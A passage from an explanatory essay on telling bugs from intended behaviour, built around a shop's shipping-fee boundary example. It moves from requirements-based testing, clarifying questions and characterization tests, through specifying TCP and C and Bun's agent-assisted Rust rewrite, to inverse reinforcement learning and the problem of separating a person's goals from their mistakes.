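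| Candidate bugs found | 78 | 117 |
| Found by this agent alone | 41 | 80 |

Both agents found 37 of the same bugs. The requirements agent found a third fewer bugs than the code agent, and a smaller share of its tests exposed a bug. In the main experiment, 34% of its tests had exposed a bug, against 13% for the code agent, so that advantage can't have come from the requirements alone. It seems best to use the code as a source of inputs and extra rules to try, and to use the requirements to judge which result is correct whenever they cover the case.

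No complete list of the applications' bugs exists, so all these counts depend on the reviewing agent. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the 169 candidates and judged all 25 genuine, though four were of uncertain importance. Luck also affects which bugs an agent finds. Three runs of each method together produced 270 distinct candidates, so repeating the experiment might have moved some bugs between the groups of 56 and 43. The difference in the kinds of bugs found was more stable, with mishandled input making up 26% to 27% of the requirements agent's bugs in each run and 42% to 48% of the code agent's.

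### Missing and mistaken requirements

Written rules help only with the behavior they cover. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input, the number of faulty versions that the tests caught fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were still accurate, but nothing prompted the tester to check invalid input.

They also tried adding a wrong rule that endorsed the bug. About 17% of the tests then expected a wrong result, but the tests still caught all 30 faulty versions because the correct rule was also on the list and its test failed. In real life, a mistaken requirement is often worse because it replaces the correct one. If the shop's policy document mistakenly promised free shipping "above 50", the tester would write a test that expects a shipping charge of 5 on an order of 50, and the code would pass because it makes the same mistake.

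Even a correct document may not outweigh the evidence of the code. In the last section, a comment that was right 95% of the time reduced the odds in favour of the charge from 99:1 to about 5:1. A document that is right 99% of the time would make the odds even. To make free shipping the better guess, the document has to be more reliable than the code on this point. Its errors must also be independent of the code's, so a manual that someone wrote by describing the program would add nothing.

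Documents that cover every such point are rare. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found the documentation of representative open-source programs too vague for writing tests. They used a model to write detailed specifications for 165 programs, with a median length of over 5,600 words, and planted faults that each broke one stated requirement. The best agent's tests caught only 55.5% of the faults, although 96% of its tests were valid. The agent usually understood the requirements but often failed to try the combination of inputs that would reveal a violation. In the shop example, a tester who had the correct policy could still miss the bug by testing only orders of 40 and 60.

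People can write better requirements if a template asks them about awkward cases. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote a Python program with ChatGPT. Some wrote no specification first. Others filled in a template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, which reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. A longer template also asked for edge cases, forbidden behaviour, tie-breaking rules and conditions that must always hold. It reduced failures by 47.2%.

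The longer template would probably have led the shop's programmer to ask about an order of exactly 50. But Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests partly on rules they considered plausible for each task, so some answers counted as failures may have been reasonable responses to questions that the task left open and that only the person who wants the program can settle.

### One question about an order of 50

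Asking that person can be quick if the question is well chosen. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, give a way to measure how good a question is. Start with a list of candidate programs, one of which does what the user wants. A question divides the list into groups, one for each possible answer, and the user's answer eliminates all the other groups. The question's power is the share of candidates that it is certain to eliminate, whatever the answer:

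power = 1 − (size of the largest group / number of candidates).

Suppose a tool is given three facts: an order of 20 should be charged for shipping, an order of 80 should ship free, and free shipping begins at some whole-number total. That leaves 60 candidate rules, from "free from 21" to "free from 80". A question about an order of 79 might eliminate only one of them, so its power is 1/60. A question about an order of 50 splits them into two groups of 30, so its power is 1/2. By halving the list each time, the tool could find the right rule in at most six questions.

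The checkout code makes the search much shorter. It changes the fee between 50 and 51, and a common mistake at a boundary is to use the wrong comparison. If that is the only mistake the programmer might have made, the candidates are "free from 50" and "free above 50". Questions about orders of 49 or 51 have no power, because both candidates give the same answer. A question about an order of 50 eliminates one of the two:

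*An order comes to exactly 50. Should shipping cost 5 or nothing?*

The manager answers "nothing", which exposes the bug. The manager doesn't need to read code or write a specification. The code showed where to ask the question, but no run of the program could have provided the answer.

This works only if the right policy is among the candidates. If the shop wanted free shipping only for members, the manager's answer about 50 would eliminate one wrong candidate and leave another. Barnaby and colleagues require every candidate program to fit exactly one answer, but that can't guarantee the list contains the program the user wants.

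The tool Socrates asks users multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour, such as whether a table should end up with one row per user or one row per user and date. It identified the intended program in every task across four kinds of work, including editing tables and batches of photographs, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of tasks. Those methods asked users to work out the correct output for an example, and users answered Socrates's questions 38% more accurately.

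### Finding the right question

In the shop we already knew where to look. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, describes a way to find such questions before anyone writes the final program:

1. A language model lists the points that the request leaves open, such as "does an order of exactly 50 qualify?"
2. For each point, it writes two temporary programs that differ only there.
3. The tool runs both programs on a proposed input and keeps the input only if the results differ.
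4. A person chooses between the two results.
5. The tool saves the input and the chosen result, both as an instruction for the model that writes the program and as a test of what it writes.

Running both programs prevents wasted effort on tests that can't distinguish the two policies. An order of 80, for example, ships free under both. In Mitsui's experiments, three models wrote 600 sets of tests for 40 tasks with a known ambiguity, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could tell the two readings apart. Mitsui's method found a distinguishing input for 92.5% of the tasks. The saved result identified the intended reading in 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another.

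A simpler method would be to have a model write several programs from the same request and look for disagreements, but Mitsui cites research showing that a model often settles on one interpretation and repeats it. If ten programs all charge 5 on an order of 50, comparing them won't show whether that charge is correct.

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) question the user after a model has written the code. They first studied about 400 bugs in code from two models. Over 80% were visible in a plain-English description of what the code did, and nearly half of these arose because the request had left something unspecified. Their system translates code into such a description, highlights lines that may not match the request and asks the user about them. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of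 programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and tasks.

Knowing when to ask is harder. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models both clear requirements and versions the researchers had made ambiguous. Only about half of the requirements the models flagged were ambiguous. If the two kinds were equally common, a model that flagged everything would get the same result. Mitsui found that models asked to review a request always mentioned the open point, but typically alongside six others. A busy manager might answer one question about shipping but ignore a list of seven, especially if the important one is near the end.

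People also make mistakes when they answer, as they did when judging Daikon's invariants. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019) describes Learn2Fix, a tool that shows the user other inputs and outputs and asks whether each one is an example of the bug. It learns to recognise the bug from the answers. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) points out that such tools assume the user is always right, and that wrong answers make the learned test oracle worse. It proposes identifying suspicious answers and asking the user those questions again.

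Asking a second manager helps because people's mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose managers answer a question like the one about an order of 50 wrongly once in a thousand times. If one manager says "nothing", the odds shift from 99:1 in favour of the charge to about 10:1 in favour of free shipping. If a second manager independently says the same, they rise to about 10,000:1.

An answer about one order still leaves the rule's scope open. For example, "An order of exactly 50 ships free" doesn't settle whether the 50 includes tax or whether a voucher is subtracted from it. Mitsui found that every failure by a model to follow a written rule happened because the rule didn't specify its scope and the model chose one. In one case, a model applied a rule so broadly that it overturned another recorded decision. Asking the models to compare the wording of the two rules did not reveal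 the problem in any of five attempts, but rerunning the program on the saved input did.

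## When should existing behaviour count as the requirement, bugs included?

Once a manager has confirmed that an order of exactly 50 should ship free, the shop can fix its checkout code, but the fix could cause trouble for software that relies on the old fee. Suppose the shop's accountant uses a program that recalculates every shipping fee and rejects orders that don't match. Its programmer worked out the fees from past orders, so the program calculates a fee of 5 for an order of 50. After the fix, it will reject orders of 50 that correctly ship free.

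### Users who depend on a bug

Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, says that if an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of its documentation. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers quotes the law and points out that users can force developers to keep behaviour the developers don't want.

The law implies that a fix can cause problems developers won't discover by studying their own program, because other people's software and habits depend on the old behaviour. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, recalls fixing a bug as a new programmer, as instructed, and then getting complaints from users who had thought it was a feature. The law is a rule of thumb, though, and it can't mean that developers should never fix anything, since every fix changes some behaviour.

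If the people responsible for a system hear such complaints and decide to keep the old behaviour, it becomes intended and is no longer a defect. The program runs as before, so no trace would show that the intention had changed.

### Recording behaviour on purpose

A characterization test records what a program currently does, whether or not that behaviour is correct. Feathers demonstrates the method on a short function that seems to remove HTML tags. He writes a test named "x" that expects the function to return nothing when given "plain text". The test fails, and the error message shows the actual result, "plain text". He copies that result into the test and renames the test to describe what he has learned.

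Characterization tests record bugs too. Working through Feathers's function by hand shows that it turns `<b>bold</b> text` into "boldtext", dropping the space. It skips a fixed number of characters at every closing tag, which is right for two-letter tag names but one too many for "b". A characterization test with this input would have "boldtext" as its expected output.

A characterization test could be identical to one of the fault-enforcing tests that language models write, but people interpret its failure differently. Feathers writes characterization tests before restructuring or rewriting code, and a failure means only that the behaviour has changed. He recommends keeping a test of odd behaviour until someone has determined that the behaviour is a bug.

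Feathers (2002) argues that the key to working with old code is knowing that you are changing one thing at a time. If a programmer rewrites the checkout code and corrects the fee at 50 in the same step, a changed fee might be the correction or a new mistake. If the rewrite is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, any difference is a mistake, and the programmer can correct the fee afterwards.

Sometimes developers keep a defect permanently. A new version is bug-for-bug compatible if it deliberately reproduces the old version's defects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which Sumner rewrote in a different programming language. The UTF-16 text format uses two or four bytes for each character, so text with an odd number of bytes must be damaged. The old Bun ignored the leftover byte and returned the rest of the text, but the new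 one crashed until Sumner made it ignore the byte too. Arguably a program should report damaged text instead of silently dropping part of it, but any software that had been reading such text relied on the old behaviour.

### Specifying TCP after the fact

*Engineering with Logic*, by Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, describes a project to write an exact specification for network software that people had already used for decades. The project covered TCP, which carries web pages and email between computers, along with the simpler protocol UDP and the sockets API through which programs use both. According to the paper, the official documents don't define precisely what makes a TCP implementation correct. In practice, the common implementations are the standard, because any new one has to work with them.

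Bishop and colleagues distinguish what existing implementations do from what existing applications assume. Suppose two shops sell through one website. On an order of 50, one charges 5 for shipping and the other charges nothing. Software that processes orders from both shops must allow for either fee. A third shop that joins the site needs to know what that software accepts, because a fee of 7 might break it.

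The researchers developed their specification in four steps:

1. They wrote a draft from the official documents, the source code of two implementations and some tests.
2. They recorded several thousand traces from FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP.
3. A checker tested whether the specification allowed each trace.
4. When it did not, they either changed the specification or classified the behaviour as a bug, then checked again.

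The final specification allowed 97% of 2,603 UDP traces from the three systems and 92% of 1,095 TCP traces from FreeBSD. Problems with the tests, the checker or the specification caused nearly all the failures.

The fourth step required a choice between two explanations for each mismatch. Bishop and colleagues generally gave priority to behaviour, and counted even strange behaviour as part of the standard because users have to cope with it. But they also listed 33 issues with the implementations, most of which "appear to us to be errors". For example, FreeBSD let a program call *listen*, which makes a socket wait for connections, on a socket in any state, and could then send malformed messages. The specification includes this behaviour, and the list describes it as an error. The researchers therefore described what the systems did separately from judging whether it was correct, and they based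 those judgements on their knowledge of the protocol.

FreeBSD's developers later fixed several of the oddities, and the researchers changed the specification to match. In Turner's terms, the specification was a model, because the researchers corrected it when it differed from the system. Bishop and colleagues suggest that developers could also test new implementations against it. That would make it a specification in Turner's sense, and somebody would first have to decide which of the 33 issues new implementations should reproduce.

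Traces also can't show whether a specification allows too much. This one lets the receiving computer combine overlapping pieces of data in any reasonable way, a choice Bishop and colleagues call debatable. A firewall might combine the pieces into something harmless and let them through, and the receiving computer might then combine them differently.

### C as programmers use it

The other project concerned C, a language used to write operating systems. C has an official ISO standard, but both programmers and compilers (the tools that translate C into machine instructions) depart from it. In *Into the Depths of C*, Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues wrote 85 questions about how C handles memory. The standard was unclear on 39 of them, and on 27 it differed significantly from practice. The researchers ran test programs on several compilers and also surveyed people. Their main survey had 15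 questions and received 323 responses, mostly from experienced C programmers.

One question was whether a program may compare the memory addresses of two unrelated objects to see which is lower. The ISO standard forbids this, but 60% of respondents expected it to work with normal compilers, and a third knew of real code that relied on it. Programs use the comparison, for example, to acquire locks in the same order every time. Memarian and colleagues decided to allow it because that seemed more useful than calling every such program faulty.

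Memarian and colleagues made the opposite decision about a similar practice. Linux and FreeBSD sometimes calculate the distance between two unrelated objects and use it to get from one to the other. The standard forbids this too, but here some compilers rely on the ban to make programs faster. Allowing the practice could lose some of that speed, while removing it from the operating systems would slow them down. The researchers found no wholly satisfactory answer and forbade it for the time being. Hyrum's law does not help with this choice, because the operating systems and the compilers depend on incompatible behaviour.

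Some behaviour that looks like a compiler bug turned out to be allowed. One test program stores 1 in a variable *x* and 2 in a variable *y*, which is next to *x* in memory. It then takes a pointer to the location just after *x*, where *y* is, and stores 11 there. When compiled with GCC, the program printed 11 for the value at that pointer but still printed 2 for *y*, although both have the same address. The C standards committee had said that compilers may take into account a pointer's provenance, meaning which object it came from. This pointer came from *x*, so the program was wrong to use it to change *y*, and the standard doesn't restrict what happens next.

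The committee confirmed the idea of provenance in 2004. *A Provenance-aware Memory Object Model for C* (Gustedt, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) reports that compilers then began to use it although nobody had clearly defined it. That draft led to an ISO technical specification, *A provenance-aware memory object model for C* (2025). Turning existing practice into a precise written rule took more than twenty years, and people had to settle disagreements that no test could resolve.

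### A rewrite in eleven days

AI agents can now rewrite a large program quickly, and someone has to decide what the new version should match. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite it by hand in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. In May 2026, about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days under his supervision.

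The agents worked to two standards, Bun's existing test suite and the old code. The test suite, which makes over a million checks, was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the new version. Sumner accepted the rewrite only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. As one agent translated a file, two more compared the translation with the old code to look for differences.

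Neither standard is likely to reveal old bugs, because the old code had already passed the tests and an agent that compares the two versions would report an accidental fix as a mistake. One bug that survived the translation let the code for storing long file names go one position past the end of an array. The translation also introduced a new mistake, a placeholder number that reduced the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects reached the lower limit and triggered the old bug, which made the new version crash.

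Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the rewrite broke something that used to work, despite more than a million checks. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Rust compiler removes a certain kind of check from released versions. One of these checks also updated a list of files, so removing it stopped the updates, and web pages sometimes failed to reload.

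The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. After building the same project 2,000 times in a test, the old version of Bun was using 6,745 MB of memory because it didn't release what it no longer needed, while the new one used 609 MB. A memory leak is a defect whatever the program is for, but if agents rewrote the shop's checkout code the same way, the new code would still charge 5 on an order of 50.

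At least one test failed because the new version was better. The test gave Bun data with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. The new version needed less memory for each level, so it read the data successfully. The test's name shows that it was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing. But it required an error even when Bun could read the data, which made an old limitation a requirement.

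Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the count of 19 includes only the problems someone noticed. But people were already relying on the new version. Simon Willison found the Rust version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch, which is a good result for a migration.

### Choosing by purpose

Whether it is a mistake to record "an order of 50 pays 5" depends on what the record is for:

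| Purpose | Effect of recording the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting accidental changes | Useful, though it also gives a warning when someone fixes the bug |
| Moving to a new language or system | Useful, because any difference in the fee points to a mistake in the move |
| Staying compatible with the accounting program | Wanted until someone updates that program |
| Finding bugs in the current code | Harmful, because the faulty fee looks correct |
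| Proving that the code is correct | Harmful, because the proof succeeds and the bug appears to have approval |

Liu and colleagues' trust in the existing code is therefore reasonable for detecting changes. For compatibility, someone still has to weigh users' dependence on the bug against the harm it does. Keeping a 5 charge for a month while the accountant updates a program costs a few customers a little money. An app that accepts any server's certificate may also have users who depend on that behaviour, perhaps because their own server's certificate is invalid, but keeping it exposes everyone else to impostors.

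Tests that record current behaviour for a migration may stay in the project for years, and a later programmer or AI agent may mistake them for requirements. A test named "currently charges 5 at 50, not confirmed" would make that mistake less likely than one named "charges 5 at 50".

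## Can a learner separate a person's goal from that person's mistakes?

Suppose a clerk works out the shop's fees by hand and charges 5 on every order of exactly 50. Does the clerk want to charge for those orders, or is it a mistake? Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with questions like this. It looks for a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number, which is higher the more the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

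Whether a learner has to infer a person's real goal depends on how the inferred goal will be used. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's true intentions, as long as the imitation works. An assistant that helps people get what they want does need their true intentions. If it infers that the clerk wants to charge for shipping on orders of 50, it will repeat the clerk's mistake, but it can correct the mistake if it infers that the clerk wants to ship those orders free.

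Some ambiguity about the goal remains even when a person never makes mistakes. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which actions are best. That ambiguity is harmless, and an observer can resolve some others by watching the person in many different environments. Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences from choices. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience unless the researcher adds restrictions.

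### One clerk, five explanations

Mistakes add an ambiguity that more observation may not remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of applying a planner *p* to a reward function *R*. The planner is whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. The result is the person's policy π, which gives their action in every possible situation:

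*p*(*R*) = π.

The learner has to infer the person's reward function, *R*, from their policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so further observation would teach it nothing.

Our clerk's policy is to charge 5 on orders up to 50 and ship larger orders free. At least five combinations of goal and planner produce it:

| What the clerk wants | How the clerk chooses | Mistakes |
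| --- | --- | --- |
| Free shipping above 50, a charge otherwise | Always picks the best action | None |
| Free shipping from 50, a charge otherwise | Picks the best action except at exactly 50 | Only at 50 |
| A charge above 50, free shipping otherwise | Always picks the worst action | Every order |
| A charge from 50, free shipping otherwise | Picks the worst action except at exactly 50 | Every order except 50 |
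| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | None, because no action is better than another |

If the clerk shares the shop's goal, the correct explanation is that the clerk wants free shipping to start at 50 and makes a mistake on orders of exactly 50. But all five explanations predict the same action on every order, so observing more orders can't help a learner choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and follows the policy. For example, the clerk might want to charge only when the total is a prime number, but carry out that goal very badly. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions.

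A learner that guesses the goal wrong can earn the person much less reward than it could have, and the difference is called its regret. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that a learner with no information about the reward function can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. For example, suppose that on a single order the fee the clerk wants is worth 1 and the other fee is worth −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. A learner that always charges has a regret of 2 if the clerk wanted free shipping. A learner that tosses a coin earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever fee the clerk wanted, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

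Probability theory shows what is missing. To use the policy as evidence about the goal, the learner has to calculate how likely the policy is for each reward function:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

The last term is the probability of each planner before anyone looks at the behaviour. For the checkout program, this was the observer's estimate that one programmer in a hundred gets the comparison wrong, which the observer can't work out from the program's behaviour.

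### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They argue in five steps that this won't identify the right goal:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's policy. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
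2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of three "degenerate" pairs. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy regardless. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs, so that the person dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst action.
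3. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct pair gives another pair that fits. It is about as simple as the correct one, but has the opposite goal.
5. The correct pair also has to describe the person's biases, so it is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The clerk's table contains all three degenerate pairs: the fixed routine, the clerk who makes no mistakes, and the clerk who gets every order wrong. It also shows why a correct explanation tends to be longer. The correct explanation here has to describe both a goal, free shipping on orders of 50 or more, and a mistake at the boundary. It is shorter to say that the clerk wants free shipping only on orders above 50 and acts perfectly. A learner that prefers short explanations will therefore make the mistake part of the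 goal.

The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If a degenerate pair takes 1,010 bits and the correct pair takes 1,100, the degenerate pair is 2⁹⁰ times as likely, or about a billion billion billion times. No observation can change that ratio, because both pairs fit everything the person does.

The first four steps need a programming language in which operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. This is a reasonable requirement, although someone could invent a strange language in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Step 5 is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of this bias would need to give its size for each person and explain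 why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds about it, so a "reasonable" explanation contains many choices that the policy doesn't determine.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Penalising programs that take a long time to run wouldn't exclude the pair with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures that follow a fixed routine in some situations and pick the action with the highest reward in others.

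### What a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function, the planner or both, which nobody can deduce from observations alone. These include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann do not give a complete list, and suggest looking for a minimal set.

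Weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations of the clerk's behaviour. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can exclude the two explanations in which the clerk gets nearly everything wrong. Assuming that people care about the results of their work also excludes the fixed routine. But these assumptions don't show whether the clerk wants to charge at 50 or does so by mistake, which is the distinction the shop most needs to make. For that, the shop needs more specific information, such as how often clerks misread "from 50" as "above 50".

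One possible source of assumptions is how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want money and infer from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to match the bet.

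If Alice is an algorithm, her code may show which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below half. But the code is evidence of her goal only if the variable named as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Similarly, a constant called *free_shipping_minimum* is evidence of a shop's policy only if it really represents the minimum order for free shipping.

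### Objections and replies

In the published reviews from NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer thought the no-free-lunch theorem was hardly new because Everitt and colleagues had already proved much the same thing about corrupted rewards. That seems fair. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity more important, and at first found too little support for the assumption in step 5 but was persuaded by the authors' response. Another reviewer complained that the paper included no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well even though they can't guarantee finding the true reward. Performing well is enough for a system that imitates people, but not for an assistant that has to recognise their mistakes.

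A more basic objection to step 5 is that an explanation can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Human behaviour comes from a brain with wants and limitations, so perhaps the shortest program for it has to represent both. The correct pair might then take 1,000 bits, while the degenerate pairs, which are built from it, take 1,010. Simplicity would favour the correct pair by about 1,000 to one.

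Physics makes this objection more appealing. A "law" that simply listed every event in history would fit all the evidence, but physicists find better laws by looking for simple ones. However, physicists want laws mainly to predict events, and the clerk's five explanations make identical predictions. The shortest program for human behaviour might also not divide into a planner and a reward function, in which case someone would have to decide which parts count as the goal. And step 4 holds even if step 5 fails, because the instructions "pick the best" and "pick the worst" are about the same length.

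*Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. It is replying to a reader who had argued, roughly, that we know from human psychology that people don't consistently act to defeat their own goals. Evolution gave people an "empathy machine" that lets them model others as being like themselves, so this interpretation feels natural and helps them predict behaviour. But for a learner without that machinery, the human interpretation is more complicated. Such a learner could predict people perfectly and still classify them as fully rational.

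The claim that preferences are not facts is much more controversial than the theorem, and the reply doesn't depend on it. Even if there is a fact about what the clerk wants, perfectly predicting the clerk's actions won't reveal it.

A realistic prior, based on what psychologists have learned about common biases, can make some goals more likely than others. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because such a prior supplies normative assumptions. Psychologists had to assume something about people's goals to identify the biases. For example, they call the effect of social security numbers a bias because they assume that nobody wants a high number to make them pay more for chocolate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example from sport. If researchers assume that a serving player earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and put reasonable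 limits on the player's possible beliefs, they can infer those beliefs from the player's choices.

### Three standard models of a person

In practice, researchers choose a planner in advance and infer only the reward function. Skalse and Abate describe the three most common choices:

- Under the optimality model, the person always takes a best action.
- Under the noisily rational model (also called Boltzmann-rational), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
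- Under the maximal causal entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. A weight, α, sets the size of the bonus.

With two actions whose values differ by *d*, a noisily rational person picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)).

The clerk from earlier who slipped at random on 10% of orders fits this formula if β*d* is about 2.2. If a mistake mattered twice as much, β*d* would be 4.4 and the clerk would slip on 1.2% of orders. Under this model, a person who makes frequent mistakes must not care much about the result. For a single choice, the entropy model gives the same formula with β = 1/α, but the two models can differ when one choice affects later ones.

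In the noisily rational model, a person never chooses a worse action more often than a better one. So the model can't describe our clerk, who wants shipping to be free at 50 but always charges for it. A learner that used this model would conclude that the clerk wants to charge.

### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate ask when a learner with the wrong model will still find a good enough reward function. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the learner can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

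| Model the learner uses | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Only behaviour that would also fit the model for some reward function with the same best policies | Only a wrong value of α |

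The noisily rational model does well here. A summary of the paper, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a person who usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random. People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the model assumes, or they may slip equally often on every order. The learner will identify the best fee in both cases, but in the second it may misjudge how much each order matters, and so rank the worse of two imperfect clerks above the better one.

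The condition in the table is exact, so among people who take every action at least occasionally, the guarantee covers everyone whose most frequent action in each situation is a best one, and nobody else. If our clerk charged on 95% of orders of 50 instead of all of them, the guarantee still wouldn't cover the clerk. Occasional slips don't affect the guarantee, however they vary with the stakes, but a habitual mistake in one situation is enough to lose it.

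All three models also need the right discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step of waiting, and a correct model of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found that the standard models tolerate no error in either, but left open whether a small error would have small effects.

### Small errors with large effects

The sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), addresses this with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

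Their explanation uses a choice between a direct route and one with a stop on the way. Suppose a courier can drive straight to the depot, which is worth 0, or stop at the shop first. The courier values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its full amount, and prefers the stop by 1 unit. The learner assumes 0.91. It could then infer a reward of −909 for driving to the shop and 1,000 for driving on to the depot, because

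−909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1.

This matches the courier's behaviour perfectly. But at the courier's real discount rate, the same rewards give −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9. An assistant that used the inferred rewards with the correct rate would skip the stop, which is the opposite of what the courier wants.

A learner can also infer the wrong reward if it has a wrong belief about the world. Suppose the courier prefers a shortcut to the main road by 1 unit. The shortcut is clear on 80% of days, but the learner thinks it is clear on 90%. Measured relative to the main road, a reward of 10 on clear days and −80 on blocked ones fits the learner's belief, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1. With the true figure, those rewards would make the shortcut 8 units worse than the main road, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −8.

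Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If β*d* is 0.02, a noisily rational clerk picks the preferred fee on 50.5% of orders, while a clerk with the opposite preference picks that same fee on 49.5%. Even after 10,000 orders, the typical random variation is half a percentage point, enough to hide which preference the clerk has. Skalse and Abate admit that such weak preferences are not very worrying alone. But they prove that the problem remains even if all rewards have a fixed overall size, because large rewards can cancel out and leave a person with almost no reason to prefer one policy to another.

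These results concern guarantees, which a single bad case can break. Few learners would choose −909 and 1,000 when a reward of 1 for visiting the shop fits just as well. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the learner to plausible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, provided that the true one is among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them. So improving the model is worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to give a nearly correct goal.

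A more realistic model can bring its own ambiguity, though. The standard models assume that each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People are often impatient about a delay that starts today but relaxed about the same delay next year, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such people does not generally contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for them.

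### Where the parallel with buggy programs holds

The terms for people and programs correspond closely:

| Program | Person |
| --- | --- |
| Intended behaviour | Reward function |
| The programmer's work, including any bugs | Planner |
| What the program does on every input | Policy |
| Trace | Demonstration |

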